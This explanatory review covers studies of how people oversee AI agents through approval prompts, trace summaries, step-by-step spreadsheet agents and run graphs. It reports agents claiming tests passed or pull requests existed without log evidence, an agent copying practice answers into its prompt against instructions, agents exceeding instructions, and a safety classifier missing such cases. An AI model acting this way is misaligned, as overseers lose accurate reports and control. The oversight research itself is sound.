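Each prompt can be difficult to answer, even apart from the number of prompts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that each one demands more working memory than current interfaces support. Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. To answer well, the overseer has to remember the agent's goal, its plan, what it has already done and its current state. She also has to judge the proposed step as an expert would and foresee its side effects.

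To answer the prompt "Update supplier record?" at step 23, the accountant needs to recall that she asked only for a reconciliation, that the new number comes from an invoice, and that the firm already had another number on file. If she has been doing other work, she may remember none of this. Clicking yes is quick, and it has been the right answer to nearly every earlier prompt.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They draw on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practices and the less she knows about the current situation, so she is least prepared when she has to take over. Their position paper brings together studies of automation, chatbots and coding agents, but does not report an experiment on people answering prompts. The claim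 about working memory follows fairly directly from what a prompt requires, while the one about long-term decline in skill depends more on studies of other kinds of work.

### Fewer prompts, better chosen

A common suggestion is that agents ask for approval less often, and only for actions that matter. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends assigning an explicit level of oversight to each kind of action, such as payments, deletions or permission changes. High-impact actions would generally need a preview, a confirmation or some other explicit approval.

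Anthropic's auto mode is a working version of this idea. Reading files and editing files within the project need no approval. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. The agent turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or when it decides on its own to ask.

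In an earlier test, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. It usually identified the missed action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. If the accountant had written "sort out any mismatches", such a classifier might have treated that as permission to change the bank details. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to the classifier could make oversight worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, and advises against using it to replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

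The company also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

Better selection deals with rarity as well as fatigue, because a larger share of the remaining prompts concern something harmful. In the invented example, 30% of the actions the reviewer sees are harmful when she sees 20, compared with 10% when she sees all 100. But better selection doesn't solve the working memory problem and could make it worse, because an overseer who hears from the agent once in two hours will know less about the run than one who has approved every step.

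A prompt that interrupts her so rarely therefore has to supply the context. Mitchell and colleagues call for interfaces that help people regain awareness of the situation, and for deliberate friction that makes them stop and think. For step 23, the prompt could show the old and new account numbers side by side, the invoice that contained the new one, and a note that the accountant's request didn't mention supplier records. She could then refuse the change, or call the supplier on the number already on file, without having watched the first 22 steps.

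## Reading the step-by-step record of a web agent

Eight of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft Research, said they would rather leave it running, do something else and review the result later. An overseer who works this way depends on the trace of the agent's steps. She has more time than someone answering an approval prompt, but she has a whole run to review. The designer has to choose between showing her every step and showing her a shorter account.

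*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this choice in three studies. The studies tested Magentic-UI's ordinary trace, then three kinds of summary, then a design that combined a summary with the trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of AI agents.

### How the trace works

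Magentic-UI (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is a prototype for studying how people and agents work together. One language model writes a plan and hands each step to other agents, which browse the web, run code or handle files. The user can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve risky actions.

The left half of the screen shows the text of the trace, which lists the task, the steps of the plan and, under each step, the agent's actions with an explanation of each. When the agent completes a step, the software collapses its actions into a short summary that the reader can expand. The right half shows the browser, live during the run and as a series of screenshots afterwards.

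An icon beside an action links to the matching screenshot. Someone who reads that the agent put a pizza in the cart can click the icon and look at the cart. This link matters because a language model writes the text, while the screenshot records what the page looked like.

The trace is stepwise, but each screenshot replaces the last one abruptly, with no marks to show what changed.

### Errors that remained after review

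In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the plans, take over the browser or try again. The researchers picked tasks that the agent sometimes failed, then checked each finished result. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or had technical faults.

| Task | Finished attempts | Wrong results | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 | An item in the log was missing from the cart |
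| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 | The agent didn't scroll through the appetizer section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 12 | 10 | The agent estimated a youth price that it couldn't find |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

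The aquarium task shows that noticing an error doesn't guarantee a correct result. The agent estimated the youth price in six attempts. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two people in the whole group realised that the agent had used prices for visitors from outside Washington State. A question from the agent alerted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

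The recipe error is hard to find in a trace for a different reason. When an agent fails to scroll, the trace has no entry showing the omission, and the resulting list looks complete.

These figures count wrong results rather than overlooked errors. They exclude mistakes that participants caught and fixed but include ones they noticed and couldn't correct.

### What people accepted as correct

Only one of the ten recipe lists was fully correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted another four as acceptable, including one with an error that the participant knew about and didn't mind. A participant who received five of the six relevant recipes called the list "probably good enough". Another participant saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and remarked that this defeated the point, but trusted the answer anyway.

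People also changed what they wanted during the task. Some added dishes to their order after seeing the menu, and others asked for a different format once they had the result. Three participants noticed that the aquarium charged different prices on different days. One wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest price, and the third only weekend prices.

An overseer may have good reasons to accept a small flaw or revise her request, so accepting an imperfect result isn't always a failure of attention. But she has to know what the agent decided for her. Magentic-UI consistently used non-resident prices for the aquarium, where claiming residency meant ticking a box, and resident prices for the Seattle Children's Museum, which listed every price on one page. The totals look equally reasonable to a reader who doesn't know which price the agent chose.

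### Three shorter versions of the trace

Participants found the full trace wordy and repetitive, so the second study tested three summaries of it. People imagined they had given an agent a task and come back to a finished run, then decided whether its answer was correct.

The Flowchart design showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. Other tools use this approach for much longer runs. The Citation design was a short paragraph justifying the answer, with underlined phrases. The Specification design listed the requirements the answer had to meet, each with a ticked or empty box, and then the assumptions behind the answer. For a family pass, one assumption was that the family wouldn't bring guests.

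Clicking part of a summary brought up the relevant screenshots, with the important details highlighted in yellow. The complete trace was available beside all three. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and followed the trace even where it was wrong, so the Specification showed a tick for any requirement the agent had recorded as complete.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
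|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

Participants caught the most errors with the Specification and took the longest. But each design had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the differences may come from the tasks. The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments. Participants could also answer that they had insufficient information. This counted as catching the error for both of the Citation's wrong answers, but for only one of the two in each other design. The ranking is therefore a reason to test the Specification further, but it doesn't prove that the Specification works better.

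### How a sensible process hid a wrong answer

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

A sensible plan can still produce a wrong answer if the agent carries out one step badly. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent's method is right: it looks up the pass and ticket prices and subtracts one total from the other. But one of the ticket prices is wrong. A flowchart of those steps would look the same whether the price was right or wrong, so the reader would have to open the screenshot to find out.

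Evidence could reassure people in the same way. Some participants accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting material for every criterion. Others missed important details or didn't open all the screenshots behind a claim, but believed they had checked thoroughly.

Leaving out the process, as the Specification did, also caused problems. People had difficulty working out how its separate items fitted together, and they turned to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation. Several wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One participant preferred the Specification because it showed this, while the other two summaries had made the results seem more certain than the run justified.

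On average, participants ranked the full Magentic-UI interface last for overall preference. The eight who also ranked the displays by how well each supported checking put it first. They disliked reading all the detail but didn't want to lose it.

### Joining the summary to the trace

The third study's interface kept the complete trace and added a Specification beneath it. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that this was unknown, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an icon beside a requirement or assumption scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted both.

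Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use a web browser freely and had a flexible limit of five minutes per task.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the average with the new interface, M₂ is the average with the ordinary trace, and s is the standard deviation. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

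| Measure | Ordinary trace | Combined interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Share of all judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, but they didn't catch more errors. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small difference in overall accuracy comes entirely from two right answers that people rejected with only the ordinary trace.

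The change in confidence could matter more than the time saved. With the ordinary trace, people rated their confidence at 5.05 when they accepted a right answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one. That doubt was useful, because an overseer who feels unsure can check again or ask a colleague. With the combined interface, the ratings were 4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones, so people were about equally confident in both cases.

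Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. In this study, a tick meant only that the agent's trace recorded the requirement as complete, although it looks like the result of a check. One participant objected that the interface presented every tick as completely certain. The experiment didn't include a version without ticks, so their effect is unknown.

### What 12 participants can show

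A group of 12 is large enough to reveal common problems. If a problem affects one user in four, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 12 will run into it. The first two studies are therefore good evidence that people overlook small errors in traces and that a plausible process can falsely reassure them. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, especially among people who don't work for a technology company.

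Twelve people are too few to measure a modest difference between two interfaces. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study doesn't show that the combined interface leaves accuracy unchanged. A study in which everyone tried both interfaces would need roughly 240 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18, assuming a moderate correlation between each person's two scores.

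The other two results are also uncertain. The interval for speed includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. Both results come from subsets of the judgments, selected by whether people had caught the error, and one subset may contain more of the easier errors than the other. Many participants also used the browser to redo the task themselves, which could have hidden a difference in accuracy between the displays.

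### Keeping only the pages that matter

A second small study, *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), supports the findings on speed and confidence. It began by measuring how much of a trace a reader needs. Two researchers reviewed 96 web agent runs and marked each step that someone would need to trace or verify the final answer. The runs averaged 12.3 steps, of which 3.1 were necessary. The rest were mostly page loading, scrolling, failed actions and abandoned searches.

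The HANSEL system uses a language model to select the relevant pages from an agent's run instead of summarising all of it. It reopens each one as a working web page, restores the agent's search terms and filters, and highlights the evidence in red. In one run, an agent was asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park. A user who spotted the wrong location could correct it on the same page and see the new results.

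Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and a conventional display of the answer with source links for another four. Both gave access to the full list of steps. When people reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. Their answers were right 82% of the time with HANSEL and 75% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Their confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it.

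The gain in speed was clear despite the small group (p < 0.001). The confidence figures combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether people became more confident in their mistakes. However, Zhang and colleagues saw some participants check that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accept the answer without examining whether those actions were correct.

Showing only selected pages can hide ones the reader needs. HANSEL included 86% of the pages that the researchers had marked as necessary, and a reader who looks only at the selection can't tell that the other 14% are missing.

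### How well agents report their own work

A closing report is shorter than any of these displays, and the agent writes it itself. In a study of coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports refer to about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. A report that short has to omit most actions, many of which won't matter to the reader.

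To estimate how much a reader could recover, the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken. The model's average score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match with the log. The researchers didn't test human readers.

A report that left out many of the agent's actions wasn't a useful warning that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. The share of actions left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened than in other sessions.

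The claims in the reports can also be wrong. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed only text searches of the test files and no test run. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge its code), but its log contained no such action. About a third of all claims described outcomes, such as tests passing or a pull request being created. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces should mark an outcome claim when the log contains no action that could have verified it.

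They couldn't establish how often agents make unsupported claims, because their automated check was unreliable. They compared a language model's verdicts with hand coding on 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't resolve. The model labelled 66 of them as supported, compared with 36 in the hand coding. Agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.185). The Specification design could have the same problem, since a working product would need software to decide which requirements to tick.

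### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents abandoned an average of 28% of the steps they had planned. To find out whether their reports reflected this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted every planned step, logged action and reported claim into six types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then compared the three sequences using two measures:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

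P is the plan, L is the log and R is the report. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both records in the same order, and |P| and |R| are the lengths of the plan and the report. Repair is positive when the report matches the plan better than it matches the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and stops, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1/3. Both claims match the plan but only one matches the log, so repair is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

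Across 2,327 sessions, the median repair score was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. However, a correlation of 0.55 between repair and divergence supports the earlier point that reports resemble the plan more as agents depart from it.

Part of that correlation follows from the formulas, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears. If the log contains every planned step in order, it also contains any part of the report that matches the plan, so repair can't be above zero. As divergence grows, higher repair scores become possible.

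Departing from the plan had no relation to whether developers later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35), so an overseer who investigated every departure would spend much of her time on harmless ones.

### Finding step 23 in the trace

For the invoice run, a Specification might show the requirement "every invoice compared with an order and a payment" with a green tick. The tick would be correct, but the accountant would not learn from it that the supplier's bank details had changed. The change might appear among the assumptions, as "treated the account number on the invoice as current", but only if the software identified it as a decision worth listing.

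HANSEL's selection method, which removes clutter from an apartment search, would probably also remove step 23, the most harmful action in this run. The method keeps the steps that support the final answer, and changing the supplier's record contributed nothing to the list of matched invoices. The web studies mainly asked people to verify answers, so they offer little evidence on how to reveal side effects.

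Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose showing which actions have no counterpart in the plan. But 87% of the actions in their data had none, largely because plans are much shorter than logs. For the accountant, the interface could narrow the list to actions that changed something outside the reconciliation spreadsheet. It should take these from the log of tool calls, since the agent's report may omit them. It should also link each one to its place in the trace. Step 23 would then be one of a few entries, and she could open it to find the invoice that the new account number came from.

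## Reviewing a spreadsheet agent one step at a time

If an agent stops after each step, an overseer can check that step and correct any mistake before later work depends on it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that works this way.

Oversight is difficult in spreadsheets because a cell normally shows a result and hides the formula that produced it. A total can look reasonable even when its formula leaves out the last ten rows.

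### When PISTA stops

PISTA appears in a panel beside the spreadsheet. After the user makes a request, it lists the actions it plans to take and some decisions she may want to make herself, such as how to treat missing values. She can edit the list before the agent starts.

PISTA then stops when it changes data or the logic of a calculation, for example by writing a formula or adding a column. It also stops when it makes a decision that shapes later steps, such as summarising the data in a pivot table rather than with formulas. It groups all the small operations needed for such a change or decision into one step.

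At each stop, the panel shows what the agent did and why, along with the formula, its input cells and the cells it fills. PISTA highlights the affected range in the spreadsheet. The user can ask about the step, edit it or let the agent continue.

When the user stops the agent, the change is already in the spreadsheet, whereas an approval prompt would have appeared before it. This matters little in a workbook, because PISTA saves the state of the sheet at every step and she can return to an earlier one. It would matter a great deal if the step sent a payment, which restoring the sheet would not reverse.

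Editing a step can make later steps out of date. Suppose the agent looks up prices at step 3, multiplies them by quantities at step 4 and adds up the results at step 5. If the user tells the agent to use a different price list at step 3, PISTA starts a new branch and regenerates steps 4 and 5. It keeps the original branch, so the user can switch between the two versions and compare the totals.

### How large a step should be

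Sabouri and colleagues based the stopping rule on a study in which eight people used an early version to plan the restocking of a food warehouse. Participants found very small steps wordy and disruptive to their work, and steps with too many operations hard to interpret and check. The study didn't compare several step sizes, so it is better evidence for this trade-off than for the particular rule.

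The early version highlighted every cell that changed. Participants found this overwhelming when a step affected many cells, and four of the eight complained that the highlighting didn't show how the agent had calculated the new values. Five were reluctant to edit a step because they couldn't predict how the edit would affect later steps, which is why PISTA has branches.

An earlier experiment did compare ways of dividing an agent's work. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) gave 18 people who regularly analysed data three versions of an AI assistant. The first solved the whole task at once. The second divided it into three phases (assumptions, plan and code), each covering the whole task. The third worked through a series of smaller goals, with assumptions and code for each.

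Each participant did two tasks with each version. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI failed every task unless a person stepped in. If a participant said a task was finished while a problem remained, the experimenter gave a hint.

| Measure | Whole task at once | Three phases | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per completed task | 543 seconds | 658 seconds | 588 seconds |
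| Tasks not completed, out of 36 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hints needed | 13 | 10 | 8 |

People felt more in control with both divided versions and said checking was easier. But the differences in time and hints were not statistically significant, and too few tasks went unfinished for a useful comparison. The trend in hints favours smaller steps, though it could easily be chance (p = 0.606).

One participant "felt less need for validation" after inspecting each step. This is reasonable if the inspections were thorough, but a final check might catch errors they missed. Four others disliked not knowing what the step-by-step version would do next. PISTA avoids that problem by showing where each step belongs in the plan.

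### PISTA against an agent that doesn't stop

Sabouri and colleagues then tested PISTA with 16 people aged 21 to 31. Twelve were graduate students and the others worked in financial analytics. Each person did one task with PISTA and another with a baseline agent, in varying order.

One task was to calculate order prices with a lookup formula, summarise the costs and colour-code the results. The other was to weight revenues by probabilities from another sheet, total them by priority and remove duplicates. The researchers created both tasks by extending real questions from Excel forums, and each task had five scored parts.

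The baseline was PISTA without its special features. It changed the spreadsheet without stopping for review and then summarised what it had done. Users therefore got all the changes at once, although the paper doesn't specify whether the cells filled in simultaneously or in quick succession.

| Measure | PISTA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the task completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
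| Average length of a prompt | 12.9 words | 27.6 words |
| Relevant points in participants' explanations of what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The finished spreadsheets were about equally good, and people using either agent left nearly half of the requirements unmet. The difference in issues was 34 against 28 across all sessions, and the paper reports no significance test for it. The count includes issues detected by the tool as well as those users spotted. Without the total number of errors in each session, readers can't tell what share people caught.

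There is better evidence that people understood more of what PISTA had done. They gave fuller explanations afterwards (p = 0.015), covering more of its steps and formulas. They may partly have been recalling the explanations in the panel, which the baseline didn't provide.

Participants also felt more in control with PISTA, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. They could correct one step with a short instruction. With the baseline, many were reluctant to ask for a correction in case the agent redid everything. Sabouri and colleagues report no completion times, so the study doesn't show how much time the stops added or saved.

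Stopping was only one of many differences between the two systems. Only PISTA had explanations, visible formulas, suggested questions, edits to single steps, branches and an editable list of requirements. Any of these could account for the gains in understanding and control. Branches were the most widely used feature, with 15 of the 16 participants using them.

Sabouri and colleagues argue that meaningful oversight requires users to take part in the run, not just review it better afterwards, and that PISTA's users caught errors that a later review would have missed. Participants said they would have overlooked some problems without PISTA, but the baseline's users had only a summary and the finished sheet. A fairer test would give another group the same explanations and formulas after the run, with the same ability to edit and branch. If that group did as well, the agent would not need to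 stop for review during the run.

Greater trust is also a mixed result, because it could lead users to miss more errors. One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking, even though PISTA's results were hardly more accurate than the baseline's.

### One formula instead of 500 highlights

Participants' complaints about highlighting led to what Sabouri and colleagues call a semantic diff. It shows the operation that produced the differences, what that operation depends on, and how much of the spreadsheet it affects, rather than marking each difference separately. They suggest the same approach for program code, where a diff might show changes by function rather than by line.

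Their example is VLOOKUP, an Excel function that finds a value in one table and returns a related value from the same row. Suppose an agent uses it to fill in the agreed price beside each of 500 invoice lines. A cell-by-cell display would highlight 500 changes, while the semantic diff would show one formula with an explanation.

Showing the formula makes a mistake in it much easier to find. If the formula uses last year's price list, all 500 prices may be wrong, yet each looks ordinary on its own. An accountant who sees 500 highlighted cells learns only that the column has changed, which she already expected, but she can see the name of the wrong sheet if she reads the formula.

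The semantic diff also shows the extent of a change by giving the range that the formula fills. However, there is little evidence that it helps people check better. Sabouri and colleagues report that participants found visible formulas helpful, but only six of the 16 used the feature that displays them. The study didn't compare this feature with highlighting alone.

### The one cell that is different

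A correct formula can still produce a wrong result in one cell. Suppose one of the 500 prices is wrong. The accountant reads the formula, sees that it uses the correct price list and continues. The wrong price is visible in the spreadsheet, but nothing marks that row. If she checks 20 cells at random, she has a 4% chance of including the wrong price.

The exception can arise in several ways, which call for different displays.

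| What is different about the cell | What the formula view shows | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice line has the wrong product code, so the lookup returns another product's price | A correct formula | A summary of the column that points out unusual prices |
| Someone had typed in a special discount, and the formula replaced it | A correct formula | The old value beside the new one |
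| The cell contains a typed number instead of the formula | The formula in the other 499 cells | A map that colours cells by their formula |

Summaries of the data have helped people find exceptions of the first kind. In the experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, one task used a list of television dramas, some of which had "Unknown" as their genre. One participant quickly spotted this in the column's statistics and corrected the AI's assumption. *Co-audit* (2023) describes a related spreadsheet tool, ColDeco, which shows the intermediate results of a calculation in extra columns and summarises the rows to help users find those that need a closer look.

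Formula maps are an older way to find a typed number in a column of formulas. *An approach for the automated risk assessment of structural differences between spreadsheets* (2009) describes maps that give cells with the same formula the same colour and show typed values in grey. The maps use a notation that gives positions relative to each cell, so a formula copied down a column counts as the same in every row. The typed number would appear as a grey cell in a coloured column. But the map wouldn't reveal the overwritten discount, because that cell now contains the same formula as its neighbours.

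The accountant therefore needs the formula and a short list of exceptions. For the discount, the display could show that 499 cells were empty before and one changed from 3.80 to 4.25. The software can produce that entry from an ordinary diff of the old and new sheets. Unusual prices are harder to list because the software needs a rule for what counts as unusual.

Smaller steps wouldn't solve this problem. The formula is already a single step, and stopping after each of the 500 cells would bring back the tedium that PISTA's rule avoids.

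### When a stop saves work

Stopping an agent for a check is most useful when an early mistake would spoil later steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) measured this with 48 people who monitored a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Each run had 8 to 16 steps, and the agent either stopped for a check at selected points or asked for one only at the end.

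The extra checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.5%. Nearly all of the benefit came from early errors, where people finished about 29% sooner. They finished about 2% sooner when the error was in the middle of a run, and the extra checks made them 4.5% slower when it was late.

Zhou and colleagues have a model of the repair work that explains this pattern. Leaving out the time needed to tell the agent what to correct, which is the same in either case, the repair takes:

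repair time = (m − i) × d + (j − m + 1) × r

Here i is the last step the user has checked, m is the first wrong step, and j is the next step she checks. She needs d seconds to inspect each step while looking for the error, and the agent needs r seconds to redo each one. The table applies the formula to a 10-step run with d = 3 and r = 10, as in one of their simulations.

| First wrong step | Repair time with a check only at the end | Repair time with an extra check after step 5 |
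|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 96 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Step 10 | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |

If the extra check takes 10 seconds, it saves 40 seconds overall when the error is at step 2, but only 5 when it is at step 10. If the run contains no error, the check adds 10 seconds. With extra checks after steps 3, 6 and 9, a late error would take slightly longer to deal with than it would without them.

How often to check also depends on the agent's reliability. For a 16-step task, under the model, it is best to check almost every step if each has a 70% chance or less of being correct, and to check only once, at the end, if each has a 99% chance.

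These recommendations minimise time and assume that the user recognises an error whenever she checks. They don't cover harm that redoing a step can't undo, such as sending money to a fraudster. For high-stakes actions, Zhou and colleagues suggest studying compulsory checks, regardless of how reliable the agent is.

### When a stop only moves the burden

Another option is to let the user decide where the agent stops. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues tested this with 24 people and another Excel agent in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026). The agent's Plan Mode asks questions, proposes a plan of at most seven steps, and lets the user run part of the plan and then look at the result.

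Only six people ran part of a plan and two edited the plan directly, but 14 praised the ability to edit or rearrange it. Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action" and consider the feeling of control valuable in itself. However, that feeling is weak evidence that someone has checked anything. The finished workbooks were similar with and without Plan Mode, although people took an average of 10.4 minutes with it and 8.8 without.

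A compulsory stop makes the user click, but it doesn't give her the knowledge she needs to judge the step. If she doesn't understand the lookup formula, being asked about it during the run is no better than finding it afterwards. She may also miss mistakes that aren't visible in any single step. For example, an agent might add tax to the prices at step 3 and again to the total at step 7. Each step looks sensible, so she will notice the error only if she remembers step 3 when she reviews step 7 or if she checks the final figure.

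Corrections also create more checking. If the user edits step 3 of a 10-step run and the rest depends on it, PISTA regenerates the seven later steps, any of which could contain a new error. One participant in the experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues worried about rereading everything after each small change. Keeping the old branch protects her earlier work, but she still has to check the new one. A display that showed which regenerated steps had changed would reduce this work.

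If PISTA's rule also covered the accounting system, it would stop the agent at step 23 of the invoice run, where the agent changes data in that system. The stop would help only if the change to the bank details were its own step. If the software bundled it with "match the packaging supplier's invoice", the accountant would see a routine step and could miss the account number inside it. She would also be less likely to look closely if she had already clicked through dozens of harmless stops. Instead, the agent could fill in the spreadsheet without interruption and stop only before changing a record outside the spreadsheet. The accountant would then review the formulas and exceptions at the end.

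## Graphs and structural comparisons of long agent runs

Some tools turn the log of a long run into a graph that an overseer can search afterwards. In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) measured 3,973 runs in which coding agents tried to fix real software bugs. The raw logs averaged 35,664 lines, while the graphs their tool drew of the runs averaged 35 nodes. The overseer sees the shape of the whole run first, then clicks a node to read what the agent did there, an approach called overview with detail on demand.

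A graph that small leaves out nearly everything, so whether a reader finds a problem depends on what gets its own node and what prompts her to click on it.

### What one node stands for

Graphectory Viewer merges identical actions into one node. In one run, an agent wrote a script that reproduced a bug, ran it while looking for the cause, and ran it again after the fix. The graph has a single node for running the script, with one colour for the search and another for the run after the fix. Clicking the node opens a tab for each step, with the agent's reasoning, action and result. Merging makes loops easy to see because the arrows return to the same node, but the reader has to open the tabs to find out whether the result changed.

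Other tools divide the record differently. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for people who run several agents at once. VibeTrace (Yan, Lei and colleagues, *From Watching to Steering*, 2026) draws a coding agent's run as a path that can branch. Atlas, a tool for research agents (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, *Atlas*, 2026), also draws the directions the agent decided against. Trace2Flow (Wu, Wang and colleagues, *From Review to Reuse*, 2026) turns a finished office task into a flow chart. Rasoi (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, *Rasoi*, 2026) maps the code an agent has changed rather than the run itself.

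| Tool | One unit | What the overview groups or leaves out | How the reader gets to the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | A piece of reasoning, a tool call or a tool's reply, in a feed | A separate timeline shows only how long the agent spent on each activity | Switch to the feed, the terminal commands or the files |
| Graphectory Viewer | One distinct action | Repeats of an action share a node | Click the node and choose a step |
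| VibeTrace | One action of 12 types, such as reading, writing or running a command | A card groups the actions of each subtask | Click the action to jump to its place in the conversation and log |
| Atlas | One turn by the agent | Options ruled out at the same point share a tile | Zoom in, open the turn's card or read the transcript |
| Trace2Flow | One operation, with arrows for the data it passes on | Tool calls that don't bear on the task | Click the operation to see its inputs, settings and outputs |
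| Rasoi | One part of the codebase, such as a service or module | Minor modules and the contents of each part | Drill down towards the code; the map doesn't show the agent's actions |

Most of these overviews present all the steps of a finished run at once. Atlas also has a "walk mode" that goes through the turns in order, and readers can switch between the two modes without losing their place. Suh and colleagues didn't test which mode helps more.

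### Looking up facts about a run

AgentGUI's evaluation shows the effect of a better layout when the information stays the same. Eight people answered questions about two runs, one shown in AgentGUI and the other in the Hermes Dashboard, an existing viewer for the same agent. The agent trained a medical image classifier in one run and repeatedly rewrote a prompt for answering medical exam questions in the other. Each run had 14 or 15 questions about the agent's overall activity, how it spent its time, the files it produced, the commands it ran and the faults it met.

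| Measure | AgentGUI | Hermes Dashboard | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 93% | 80% | 0.031 |
| Average time per question | 90 seconds | 145 seconds | 0.023 |

With so few people, Zhao and colleagues used a test that relies only on each participant's difference between the two displays. If the display made no difference, each person's result would be equally likely to favour either one. The test therefore tries every way of reversing the signs of the eight differences:

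p = (number of sign patterns with an average difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction) / 2⁸

Of the 256 patterns, 8 gave an accuracy difference that large, so p is 8/256, or 0.031. The lowest possible p is 2/256, or 0.008, which occurs only when all eight differences point the same way. The questions about time reached that value, so every participant answered them faster with AgentGUI. This makes sense because the dashboard gave only a timestamp for each message, so people had to work out the durations themselves.

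The gain in accuracy is less certain. One person scored only 50% with the dashboard, and without that score the dashboard average would have been about 84%. Participants also learned from the quiz where to look in each display, which an overseer with a vague worry has to work out herself.

Participants answered questions about facts of the run, not about whether the agent had acted rightly. In one run, the agent copied answers to its practice questions into the prompt it was writing, which its instructions forbade. It then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the hidden test. A participant could correctly say which files the agent wrote and how long it took without objecting to the copying.

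Graphectory Viewer's own test had the same limit, but the difference in scores was much larger. Five people had to find runs with certain features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times or an output longer than 20,000 characters. None of the tasks required them to judge the agent's work. With ten minutes for each set of five tasks, they got 21 of 25 answers right with the graph and 2 of 25 with a text viewer. Jyu and colleagues point out that the tasks suited visual search and that everyone used the graph second.

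### Errors in red and a second branch

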